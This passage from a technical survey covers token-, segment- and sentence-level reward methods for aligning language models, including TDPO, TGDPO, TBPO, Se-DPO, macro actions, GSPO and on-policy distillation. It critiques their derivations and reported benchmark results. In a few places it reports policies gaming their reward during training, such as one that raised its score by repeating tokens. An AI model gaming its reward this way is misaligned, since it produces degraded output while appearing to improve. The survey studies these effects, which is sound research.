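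Such weights break the cancellation that DPO depends on. A token's implicit reward is its true reward plus a shaping term, which is the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. With equal weights, the shaping terms cancel along a response except for the value of the prompt, which both responses share. Suppose a two-token response has a value of 1.5 after its first token and 0 at both ends. Its shaping terms add up to 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. If the second token counts three times as much as the first, they add up to 1.5 − 4.5 = −3. The other response passes through different states, so its shaping terms have a different sum, and the weighted loss includes this difference as well as the difference in true reward.

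Most derivations of token-level losses meet this obstacle in another form. They treat the choice of each next token as a separate problem, in which the policy trades the token's reward against a KL penalty of strength βₜ. The solution satisfies

r(s, a) = βₜ log( π\*(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) + βₜ log Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities of the next token add up to 1. DPO has one such normaliser per prompt, which cancels. Here there is one for every stretch of text, and the two responses contain different text after their first difference. The normalisers remain even if all the weights are equal, because each problem takes the rest of the response as given, whereas DPO's derivation optimises the response as a whole.

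*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) avoids the issue by writing the weighted reward with a single normaliser per prompt. Of the four methods below, TDPO eliminates the normalisers algebraically, TGDPO and Se-DPO drop them, and TBPO estimates them.

### TDPO: divergence at every token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, score a token by its advantage under the reference model. An advantage subtracts the average over possible next tokens, which removes Z(s) because it is the same for all of them:

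A(s, a) = β log( π\*(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) + β KL( π₀ ‖ π\* )

The last term is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities after the text s. In the earlier example with β = 1, where DPO's implicit rewards were 0.27 for "Canberra" and −3.73 for "Sydney", the divergence is 0.69. Adding it to the implicit rewards gives advantages of 0.96 and −3.04, which equal the true rewards of +2 and −2 minus the reference model's average reward of 1.04.

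Adding up the advantages in each response and applying the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss of the first version, TDPO₁:

−log σ( u − [ β D(rejected) − β D(chosen) ] )

where D is the sum of the divergences along a response. The term u is the same as in DPO. D(rejected) discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model along rejected responses. D(chosen) has the opposite sign, so more drift along chosen responses lowers the loss. To keep training stable, Zeng and colleagues changed this in a second version, TDPO₂, which treats D(chosen) as a constant when computing gradients. It also multiplies the bracket by a factor α, which they set to 0.5 after larger values made the reward hard to raise.

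Unlike the usual KL penalty, which averages over the policy's choices, D averages over the reference model's. D therefore grows quickly when the policy gives very little probability to a token that the reference model often uses, which helps to preserve variety. However, TDPO doesn't assign credit, because it multiplies every log-ratio in u by the same factor β and so weights all tokens in a response equally.

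In tests with GPT-2 Large on film reviews, DPO moved the model away from the reference model much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. TDPO₂ narrowed this gap and produced more positive reviews at a given distance from the reference model. Zeng and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. Accuracy, measured against the chosen test responses, was 59.4% for DPO, 60.1% for TDPO₁ and 67.3% for TDPO₂. They measured diversity as entropy over 25 sampled responses, which was 3.2 for DPO, 4.7 for TDPO₁ and 4.9 for TDPO₂. A version of DPO that only replaces the divergence with one averaged over the reference model's choices also reached 4.7, but its accuracy was 54.7%. The direction of the divergence may therefore explain most of the added diversity, but only TDPO₂ was much more accurate than DPO.

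### TGDPO: weights from an earlier DPO model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, bring an existing token-level reward into the loss. They first train an ordinary DPO model and compute its implicit reward r̂ for every token in the data. They then train a new policy on

−log σ( Σ (1 + α r̂) β log(π/π₀) − Σ (1 − α r̂) β log(π/π₀) )

where the first sum runs over the chosen tokens and the second over the rejected ones. A chosen token counts more if the DPO model made it likelier, and a rejected token counts more if the DPO model made it less likely.

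The derivation leaves a difference δ between the two responses' weighted normalisers. Zhu and colleagues justify dropping it with a theorem that δ changes neither the direction of improvement nor the ranking of policies, because δ doesn't depend on the policy and the sigmoid always increases. This is true for a single pair, but training averages over many pairs, each with its own δ, and δ affects how much each pair counts. If φ is the difference between the two sums, a pair's gradient has the factor σ(−φ − δ). When φ is 0 and δ is 2, this factor is 0.12, but dropping δ raises it to 0.5. The theorem would also make SimPO's margin irrelevant, since that is a constant subtracted inside the sigmoid, yet the researchers tuned it for each SimPO run, with values from 0.5 to 3.

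The main experiments used instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate reward model picked the best and worst as the training pair. TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard, both without length or style control. Training longer, until the loss levelled off, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 41.7% to 30.7% for DPO and from 39.8% to 4.6% for SimPO, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9%.

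It is unclear whether the token weights produced these gains. In that last experiment, r̂ was 0.01 times the DPO model's log-ratio and α was 0.5, so a token whose probability the DPO model had quadrupled would get a weight of 1.007. TGDPO should therefore have behaved almost exactly like DPO with the same β of 0.1, but DPO scored only 34.8% at that setting. Either the code scales the token rewards differently from the published formula, or something other than the token weights produced the gain.

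The choice of token reward mattered much more in a run that started from a model without preference training. TGDPO scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with DPO's token rewards and 26.9% with SimPO's. DPO itself scored 9.9% and SimPO 16.4%.

### TBPO: preferences between next tokens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* that methods such as TDPO still model preferences between whole responses. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a preference at every token position. The probability that the chosen response's token is preferred to the rejected response's token is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, where each token is scored given its own preceding text. The score is the token's expected future reward under the reference model in the TBPO-Q variant and its advantage in the TBPO-A variant.

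For each position, TBPO computes

R = [ w · ( π(b) / π₀(b) ) / ( π(a) / π₀(a) ) ]^β

If the policy is optimal, R equals the odds that b beats a. Training fits R to the odds in the preference data, a technique called density-ratio matching. At the paper's settings, the loss for one position is (R + log R − 1) / 4, and TBPO averages it over positions.

The factor w corrects for the difference between the preceding texts. In TBPO-Q, w is the normaliser after the rejected text divided by the normaliser after the chosen text. A small network attached to the policy learns to predict both normalisers. TBPO-A replaces them with divergences, as TDPO does, and estimates the divergences from token probabilities. If the chosen response is already ahead, w is below 1 and the next token gets less of the credit.

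Nguyen and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model recovers the optimal policy for TDPO's objective, but their assumptions are strong. TBPO compares tokens by position, even when they are unrelated. With "The capital is Canberra" and "It is Sydney", it would compare "capital" with "is" and "is" with "Sydney". It ignores tokens beyond the end of the shorter response. The proof also multiplies the probabilities at successive positions to get the preference between longer stretches of text. If the chosen token wins with probability 0.7 at each of two positions, the probability of preferring the chosen text is 0.49 and that of preferring the rejected text is 0.09, though the two should add up to 1.

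The experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with two versions of UltraFeedback. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, which don't measure agreement with preferences. TIS-DPO weights each token by comparing the probabilities that two auxiliary models assign to it.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
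| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |
| TBPO with w fixed at 1 | – | 68.4 |

The last row is the most direct evidence on whether the non-cancelling terms matter. Ignoring them lowered TBPO's score by about 2 points, or half of its lead over DPO. The other half came from the position-by-position loss.

On 200 dialogue prompts, two judge models preferred TBPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 95 to 98% of the time, compared with 86 to 88% for DPO. TBPO's answers were also shorter and had the best balance across three measures of diversity. TDPO, like DPO, had lower entropy and more repetition between samples, so TDPO's own diversity result may not fully carry over to other models.

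TBPO tolerated some label noise. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the Llama 3 pairs, TBPO's average fell to about 67.5, still above DPO's score with clean labels. *PORT* (2026) designs its token weights for noisy labels. TBPO's training took 41 to 54% longer than DPO's, while TIS-DPO's took three times as long as DPO's.

### Se-DPO: a KL strength for each position

Since DPO's token rewards shift during training, weights computed beforehand can go out of date. Se-DPO recomputes them at every step. It starts from an objective with a separate KL strength βₜ at each position and minimises

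−log σ( Σ cₜ r̂ₜ − Σ cₜ r̂ₜ )

again with chosen tokens in the first sum and rejected ones in the second. Here r̂ₜ is the policy's own current implicit reward, and cₜ is the token's credit. A very small network computes the credit from the size of r̂ₜ and the reference model's entropy at that position. Credits average 1 within each response, and all of them equal 1 for the first 4% of training.

A proposition in *Se-DPO* motivates the two inputs. To keep noise in the total low, a token's credit should be proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of the noise in its estimate. Entropy is used as a proxy for that variance, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86. But the network is trained on the preference loss, which doesn't guarantee that it learns these proportions.

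The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the normalisers don't cancel and calls its loss an approximation. Its weights also conflict with its solution for the token reward, in which βₜ multiplies the log-ratio. Under that solution, a weaker KL penalty should give a token a smaller weight, but the paper sets cₜ = β/βₜ, which gives it a larger one. Se-DPO therefore makes more sense as a practical way of reweighting DPO's loss than as a solution to its stated objective.

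TGDPO and Se-DPO can also weight the same token in opposite ways. If DPO training has made a token in a chosen response less likely, TGDPO lowers its weight, treating it as a bad token in a good answer. Se-DPO's credit ignores the direction of the change, so the same token can get a larger weight, which pushes its probability up more strongly.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the ArmoRM reward model labelling the pairs. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions, and a language model rates the answers out of 10. Frozen credits are Se-DPO's credits fixed at the end of the 4% warm-up.

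| Method | AlpacaEval 2, plain | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6 | – | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| SimPO | 37.0 | 41.2 | 28.1 | 7.8 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Frozen credits | 41.2 | – | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but its lead remained after length control. Freezing the credits early in training brought only a small gain, though this was a harsh test of fixed weights because token rewards are still close to zero at that stage.

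The MT-Bench result is worrying because Se-DPO scored a full point below the model it started from. In a second run, with pairs labelled by a different model, its ratings exceeded 9 for writing and the humanities but were 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. The plain win rates for DPO, SimPO and TGDPO match those in Zhu and colleagues' paper to the last digit, which suggests that they are not from new training runs and that the comparison with Se-DPO is less direct than it looks.

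### What happened when others ran TDPO

Three later papers used TDPO as a baseline, so readers can compare its developers' results with those of other groups. Zhong and colleagues included it in their tests of RTO.

| Source | Model and measure | DPO | TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, dialogue accuracy | 59.4 | 67.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 17.40 | 20.13 |
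| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, plain | 12.23 | 11.97 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard, plain | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM pairs, AlpacaEval 2, plain | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM pairs, Arena-Hard | 36.2 | 36.7 |
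| Nguyen and colleagues | Mistral 7B, six-test average | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, six-test average | 66.2 | 67.9 |

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, TDPO beat DPO by 2.7 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but lost by 0.3 points on the plain win rate. TDPO's answers were probably shorter, so which method did better depends on whether one accepts the length correction. On Arena-Hard, TDPO tied with DPO under style control and lost by 1.5 points without it.

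TDPO's large lead thus appears only in its developers' experiments, which used a smaller, older model and a different measure. Developers have more reason to tune a new method carefully than to tune its rivals. The later tests may be biased against TDPO, because it was then the rival. Zhu and colleagues ran it with DPO's settings and a KL-penalty scale of 0.01. If that scale is TDPO₂'s α, it is a fiftieth of the recommended value and makes the method almost identical to DPO. Nguyen and colleagues generally followed the settings from TDPO's paper or code, and still found it worse than DPO on one model and better on the other. The reported leads of TGDPO, TBPO and Se-DPO over DPO also come mainly from their developers, so they may well shrink too.

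### Learning from a fixed set of responses

All four methods train on recorded responses and get no feedback on what the current policy would write. Suppose the reference model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.60, "Sydney" with 0.30 and "Melbourne" with 0.10, and the only training pair has "Canberra" as the preferred answer and "Sydney" as the rejected one. If training lowers "Sydney" to 0.02 and raises "Melbourne" to 0.38, DPO's loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.57, but the policy is still wrong 40% of the time.

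Token weights can't correct this, because they apply only to tokens in the recorded responses. TDPO's divergence covers every possible next token, but only those that would follow recorded text, and it penalises good and bad departures from the reference model alike. In the TGDPO and Se-DPO experiments, the pairs are sampled from the starting model, so they match the policy at first but aren't updated as it changes. RTO samples new responses from the current policy throughout training and scores every token in them, so it can penalise "Melbourne" as soon as the policy produces it, if its reward models give the mistake a low score.

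## Do phrases or sentences make a better unit than tokens?

A policy chooses one token at a time, but a single token carries little meaning. Several groups have therefore rewarded phrases or sentences, so that a long response still receives many rewards. In the most direct comparison, rewarding phrases worked better than rewarding tokens, sentences or whole responses, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers rescaled the rewards. Other groups kept one reward per response and changed the unit that the training algorithm works with.

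### Why a token may be too small

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, object that a token is often only part of a word. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes "Brit", "ce" and "redd", whose contribution depends on the letters that follow. Reward models usually process text left to right, so they score each fragment without the rest of the word.

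Suppose a policy writes "Canberra" as two tokens, "Can" and "berra". After "The capital is Can", the answer could still turn into "Canada". If the policy continues correctly 90% of the time, and the right and wrong answers score +2 and −2, then "Can" has a value of 1.6 and "berra" adds the remaining 0.4. The fragment's value is well defined, but it depends on the policy, which changes during training, and the reward model has to estimate it from text that other models wrote. A reward model that scores the complete word doesn't have to estimate the value of a fragment.

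*S2T-RLHF* also argues that because annotators compare whole responses and often disagree, dividing their verdicts too finely may amplify the errors in them. Wu and colleagues' annotators mostly agreed about which sentences were false but rarely about where an error began, which supports the view that people judge larger units more reliably. However, a single score for a larger unit doesn't identify the wrong word inside it.

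### Cutting text where the next token is uncertain

Yin and colleagues start a new segment wherever the entropy of the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities exceeds a cutoff, which is 1.75 in most of their runs. They assume that the words inside a phrase are easy to predict from the words before them, and that the first word of a new phrase is harder to predict.

High entropy means that many continuations are possible, not that the choice between them is important. An even choice between "Canberra" and "Sydney" has an entropy of only 0.69, so the city's name wouldn't start a new segment, and one score would cover the name and the words before it.

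The reward model scores each segment and averages the scores, as Yang and colleagues had tried with tokens. It then learns from ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding 1 to every segment's score leaves this loss unchanged, because both responses' averages rise by 1. But PPO sums the rewards, so a response with 30 segments would gain 30 points and one with 10 segments only 10. Without a sensible zero point, an arbitrary constant therefore determines whether PPO favors longer or shorter responses.

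To set the zero point, Yin and colleagues estimate the typical reward at each position in a response. With p for a segment's number divided by the total number of segments, they fit

Mean(p) = a log p + b

and a second equation of the same form for the standard deviation. They subtract the mean from each segment's reward and divide by the standard deviation. The position matters because responses often open with a polite phrase that says little and scores low. If developers subtracted one overall mean, every greeting would cost the policy reward, and it would learn to leave greetings out.

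This correction is flawed because it makes a segment's reward depend on how much the policy writes afterwards. The fifth segment, for example, is halfway through a response of ten segments but only a tenth of the way through one of 50. Attention-based redistribution has a similar weakness. After the correction, Yin and colleagues divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens and run PPO as usual.

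### Segments against the alternatives

The main experiment started from Phi3-mini Instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each unit and then a policy with PPO. The table gives win rates in per cent and the average length of the AlpacaEval 2 answers in characters.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | Length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
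|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 7.58 |

Segment-level rewards did best on every measure. Token-level rewards scored about the same as whole-response rewards on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but 4.1 points lower on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction here. The policy trained on token-level rewards gave shorter answers on both benchmarks, which may explain part of the Arena-Hard gap.

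AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of roughly 1.6 to 2 points. A 3-point lead in one pair of runs could therefore be luck. Luck is less likely given the results from two other starting models, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

| Unit of reward | Phi3.1-mini, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Phi3.1-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
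|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.93 | 14.5 | 16.31 | 10.4 |
| Whole response | 19.39 | 19.5 | 21.20 | 18.7 |
| Token | 22.48 | 23.2 | 23.84 | 26.0 |
| Segment | 26.19 | 28.5 | 25.11 | 30.4 |

Segments beat tokens in all six comparisons across the two tables, by 1.3 to 6.8 points. Here tokens also beat whole responses on both benchmarks, so the poor Arena-Hard score of tokens on Phi3-mini Instruct looks like an exception. That model had gone through DPO before these experiments, but one model isn't enough to tell whether that was the reason.

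The case for phrases over sentences is weaker because Yin and colleagues trained only one policy with sentence rewards. Their "sentences" also end at commas, colons and line breaks, so many are clauses, and the phrases are not much shorter. The better cutoffs, from 1.75 to 2.25, produced phrases averaging 10 to 22 tokens. Yin and colleagues equate this with three to seven words, but at the usual three quarters of a word per token it would be about 8 to 16. The two versions may therefore differ more in where they split the text than in how long the pieces are.

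A cutoff of 1.5, which makes segments shorter, gave a weaker policy. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that segments need to be complete in meaning. They didn't try arbitrary cuts of the same average length, which would have separated the effect of meaning from the effect of length.

Rewarding any of the finer units led to higher accuracy on GSM8K than rewarding whole responses, although the training prompts were general instructions. Phi3-mini Instruct scored 81.6% before this training. Whole-response rewards lowered its accuracy to 77.8%, while sentence rewards raised it to 84.1%, segment rewards to 86.7% and token rewards to 87.3%.

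### How much depends on the rest of the recipe

Yin and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, again starting from Phi3-mini Instruct.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | Length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| No normalisation | 19.64 | 24.10 | 2,446 | 29.9 |
| One mean and deviation for all segments | 17.34 | 22.11 | 2,420 | 31.3 |
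| Mean and deviation of final segments | 20.30 | 24.72 | 2,551 | 29.2 |
| Reward on the segment's last token | 25.98 | 34.53 | 2,666 | 39.1 |
| Full reward repeated on every token | 26.34 | 23.48 | 1,795 | 23.0 |
| Response-level model scores the segments | 14.39 | 6.46 | 691 | 11.1 |
| Segment model's average, paid at the end | 27.15 | 28.20 | 2,079 | 30.9 |

On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the choice of normaliser affected scores more than the choice of unit. Replacing the position-dependent normalisers with simpler ones lowered the segment-level score by 11 to 14 points, while segments scored only 3 points higher than tokens. With simpler normalisers, segments would have scored well below both tokens and whole responses. Yin and colleagues built the token-level reward model by setting the entropy cutoff to zero, but they don't say whether its rewards also received position-dependent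 normalisers. If they didn't, better scaling could explain the segments' entire lead. On Arena-Hard, simpler normalisers lowered the score by only 3 to 5 points.

Splitting a segment's reward evenly among its tokens is hard to justify in theory. Suppose "The capital is Sydney" is one segment with a reward of −2, and the same segment with "Canberra" gets +2. If PPO receives the whole reward at the last word, the rewards for the two cities differ by 4. An even split puts a quarter of the reward on each word. Since PPO doesn't credit a token with earlier rewards, the choice of city then makes a difference of only 1, and the rest of the credit goes to "The capital is".

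Splitting a segment's reward evenly across its tokens scored 5 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 than giving the whole reward at the segment's last token. Zhong and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction when they moved RTO's token rewards to the ends of sentences. But giving the reward at the last token left the plain win rate unchanged and raised the Arena-Hard score to 39.1, the best in any of Yin and colleagues' runs. It also made answers 18% longer on AlpacaEval 2. A developer who doesn't accept the length correction would therefore give the reward at the last token.

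Yin and colleagues argue that very negative rewards normally discourage rambling, and that answers grew longer because giving zero to all the other tokens in a segment diluted this effect. Both versions give the same total reward, however, so any dilution must arise in PPO's advantage estimates. Repeating the full reward on every token does change the total, since a ten-token segment then counts ten times. With this change, answers became shorter and the Arena-Hard score fell below the starting model's 25.1.

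The last two rows test the reward model and the placement of its rewards separately. Results were much worse when an ordinary response-level model scored segments, which fits the earlier evidence that such models often judge unfinished text poorly. When the segment model gave a single score for the whole response, it did no better than the response-level model (27.15 against 27.05). Its advantage appeared only when the policy received rewards within the response.

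One of the paper's examples suggests why token scores may mislead a policy. During PPO training, a response to "What causes earthquakes?" repeated its closing sentence about tectonic plates several times. The segment model gave the repeats consistently low rewards, but the token-level model still gave high rewards to some of their tokens, even in the second repeat. In a normal text about Buddhism, the token-level model often gave high rewards to only some of the letters in a word, such as "Truths". A token-level model takes the earlier text as input and could in principle penalise repetition, so the example shows only that this particular model failed, not how common such failures are.

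### Sentences

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, reward each sentence by the change it causes in a running score, as RED does for tokens. Unlike RED, they train the reward model for this purpose. With Rᵢ for the running score after sentence i, a response's total is

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁)

and this total enters the Bradley-Terry loss. If all the weights were 1, the intermediate scores would cancel, as in RED, and the model would be an ordinary response-level one. The sentence-level information therefore depends on unequal weights. An attention mechanism learns them by comparing each partial response with the finished one, so a sentence's reward again depends on text that comes after it.

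This model chose the better response on RewardBench 2.7% more often than a response-level model with the same 8-billion-parameter base and training data, and over 4% more often in reasoning. Qiu and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter policies and compared their answers on AlpacaEval prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the policy trained on sentence rewards won against each of the others.

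| Rival policy | Plain | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Response-level rewards | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Token-level rewards | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Response-level model, score differences per sentence | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| Sentence model, total paid at the end | 55.8 | 53.4 |

After length control, the lead over response-level rewards shrinks to 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error for 805 prompts. Each policy also comes from a single random seed. Sentences still clearly beat tokens after the length correction, and the token-trained policy was no harder to beat than the starting model. Yin and colleagues found a much better result for tokens.

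The design of the reward model also mattered here. Qiu and colleagues tested a variant that averaged the raw scores at the ends of sentences, much as Yin and colleagues do with segments. The policy trained with this variant did worse than the one trained on response-level rewards. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment without special markers at sentence ends, the variant's policy had a win rate of 57.6% against the response-level policy, but only 49.8% after controlling for length.

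*S2T-RLHF* compares sentences and tokens within one method. It divides a response-level score among the sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The sentence-only version splits each share evenly among the sentence's tokens, while the token-only version starts by giving every sentence an equal share. GPT-4o-mini preferred the combined version to the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%. It preferred the combined version to standard RLHF by a similar margin, 53.0% to 36.5%, so sentence rewards alone appear to have helped little. The combined version's lead over the token-only version was smaller, at 48.6% to 41.6%. When a reward model judged the answers instead, the sentence-only version came closer to the combined version than the token-only version did, so it is unclear which of the two is better.

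The paper mainly claims that sentence rewards make training more stable. In the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed from step to step by an average of 0.0013 with sentence rewards, 0.0062 with token rewards and 0.0113 with standard RLHF. But the reported spreads over three seeds were 0.02 to 0.03, several times larger than the differences between the methods. By steps 5,000 to 6,000 the three averages were close, at 0.0087, 0.0095 and 0.0111. Still, token rewards moved the policy further from the reference model late in training, and the token-only version was more prone to early instability at high learning rates.

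### The unit that the optimiser updates

Yin et al. and Qiu et al. change which piece of text gets a reward, but PPO still compares probabilities and limits updates one token at a time. The unit for rewards and the unit for updates are separate choices, so a developer can group tokens in the optimiser while keeping one reward per response.

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups tokens into "macro actions", by default five consecutive tokens each, so a 200-token response becomes 40 actions. The policy still generates one token at a time. During training, the algorithm multiplies the token probabilities within each group, averages the group's value estimates, and computes one advantage and one clipped update for the group.

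Grouping tokens reduces the number of actions between early tokens and the final reward. With groups of five, a token 50 places before the end is ten actions away, so at λ = 0.95 the final score's weight in its advantage rises from 0.08 to 0.60. For a token 200 places before the end, the weight rises from almost nothing to 0.13. Ordinary PPO with λ at about 0.99 would give the final score similar weights, so the main comparison, which used 0.95 for both methods, doesn't separate the effect of grouping from that of a larger λ.

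On Reddit summaries, a 2-billion-parameter policy trained with macro actions needed 1,700 updates to reach a learned reward that ordinary PPO reached in 3,700. At the end of training, people preferred its summaries to those from ordinary PPO in 74% of comparisons. The figure was 69% for a 7-billion-parameter version. In dialogue, the figures were 52% and 56%. Each of these percentages comes from 50 comparisons and has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the preference is clear for summaries but not for dialogue. In programming, where tests check the answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with macro actions solved 9.5% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 7.0% for ordinary PPO.

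Cutting at meaningful boundaries made little difference. Chai and colleagues compared groups of five tokens with phrases from a grammatical parser. On summaries, both beat ordinary PPO in 78% of GPT-4's comparisons. In dialogue, phrases won 62% and fixed groups 58%, a gap of two comparisons out of 50. Treating the whole response as a single action earned the highest learned reward on summaries, while groups of ten tokens did best in dialogue. The benefit thus seems to come from fewer steps between a token and its reward. These results concern the unit the optimiser uses, so complete phrases could still help a reward model that has to score them.

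The macro-action experiments also show that repetition can occur when the reward covers the whole response, not just with token-level rewards. Chai and colleagues had to stop training early on a question-answering task because the policy began raising its score by repeating tokens.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, go as far as treating the whole response as the optimiser's unit. Their algorithm, GSPO, keeps GRPO's response-level advantages but replaces the separate probability ratios of the tokens with a single ratio:

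s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

Here π_old is the version of the policy that wrote the response, |y| is the number of tokens, and s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Clipping keeps or drops the whole response. In the main experiment, the upper limit on s was 1.0004. If one token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1.5 times as likely and the others don't change, s reaches that limit.

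Zheng and colleagues argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". In GRPO, each token's ratio is meant to correct for the difference between the old and new policies, but this correction works only on average over many samples, and each position has just one. The resulting noise builds up over long responses. The problem arises only when developers take several gradient steps on one batch, because GSPO and GRPO make the same update on the first step.

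The experiments trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its subnetworks for each token, on mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks activated for the same response had changed, which made token probabilities jump. GRPO needed a special procedure to train normally. GSPO trained stably without it and scored higher with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens.

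Clipping whole responses, rather than the ratio itself, may explain most of GSPO's effect. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that removed the ratio from GSPO's update but kept this clipping. The learning curves with and without the ratio mostly overlapped.

The table compares the units in these methods.

| Method | Unit that gets a reward | Unit of the probability ratio and clipping |
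|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | Whole response | Token |
| Yin and colleagues | Segment | Token |
| Qiu and colleagues | Sentence | Token |
| Chai and colleagues | Whole response | Group of tokens |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whole response | Whole response |

GSPO's success is therefore not evidence against token-level rewards, because by its own principle, a reward for each token would call for an update for each token. Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the response-level ratio but allows each token a different advantage. It equals GSPO when all the advantages in a response are the same, and they present no experiments in which the advantages differ. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, still builds on GSPO.

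Other researchers consider the whole response too coarse a unit for the optimiser. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a ratio shared across the response hides differences between tokens and often needs clipping so tight that learning slows. *SSPO* (2025) instead uses parts of sentences, and *HISPO* (2026) uses segments derived from entropy, applying the idea behind Yin and colleagues' reward model to the optimiser.

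## Can a stronger model supply the reward for each token?

In the methods described so far, token scores come from annotators, preference pairs or checked answers. On-policy distillation takes them from a second language model, usually a stronger one. It doesn't need labels or a reward model, and several large labs now use it. But its scores measure how closely the two models agree, and agreement can rise while the responses get worse.

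### How the teacher scores a token

Papers on this method call the policy the student and the second model the teacher. The student writes a response, and the frozen teacher computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens. With π for the student and q for the teacher, the reward for token t is

log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Suppose that after "The capital is" the student gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 and "Sydney" 0.40, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. "Canberra" gets a reward of log(0.98 / 0.60) = +0.49, and "Sydney" gets log(0.02 / 0.40) = −3.00. The average reward, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.60 × 0.49 − 0.40 × 3.00 = −0.90. As *D²-OPD* (2026) notes, this average equals minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it is never positive. It is zero only when the student's probability for every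 token matches the teacher's.

Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, so the student gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation instead scores text the student wrote. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes the version above as the most widely adopted. That version scores only the tokens the student sampled. Comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary at every position would be more exact but would take a lot of computation.

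Many implementations use each reward directly as the token's advantage and ignore the rewards of later tokens. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that this shortcut makes the update biased but less noisy. To reduce the divergence between the models over whole responses, a token's advantage would have to include the rewards of all later tokens. Without them, a token isn't penalized for leading the student into text where the models disagree. Doubling the length of a response multiplies the worst-case bound on the variance by 4 with the shortcut and by 16 without it. These are only upper bounds, but a toy experiment with a very small network showed the same tendency.

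### How it differs from the implicit reward

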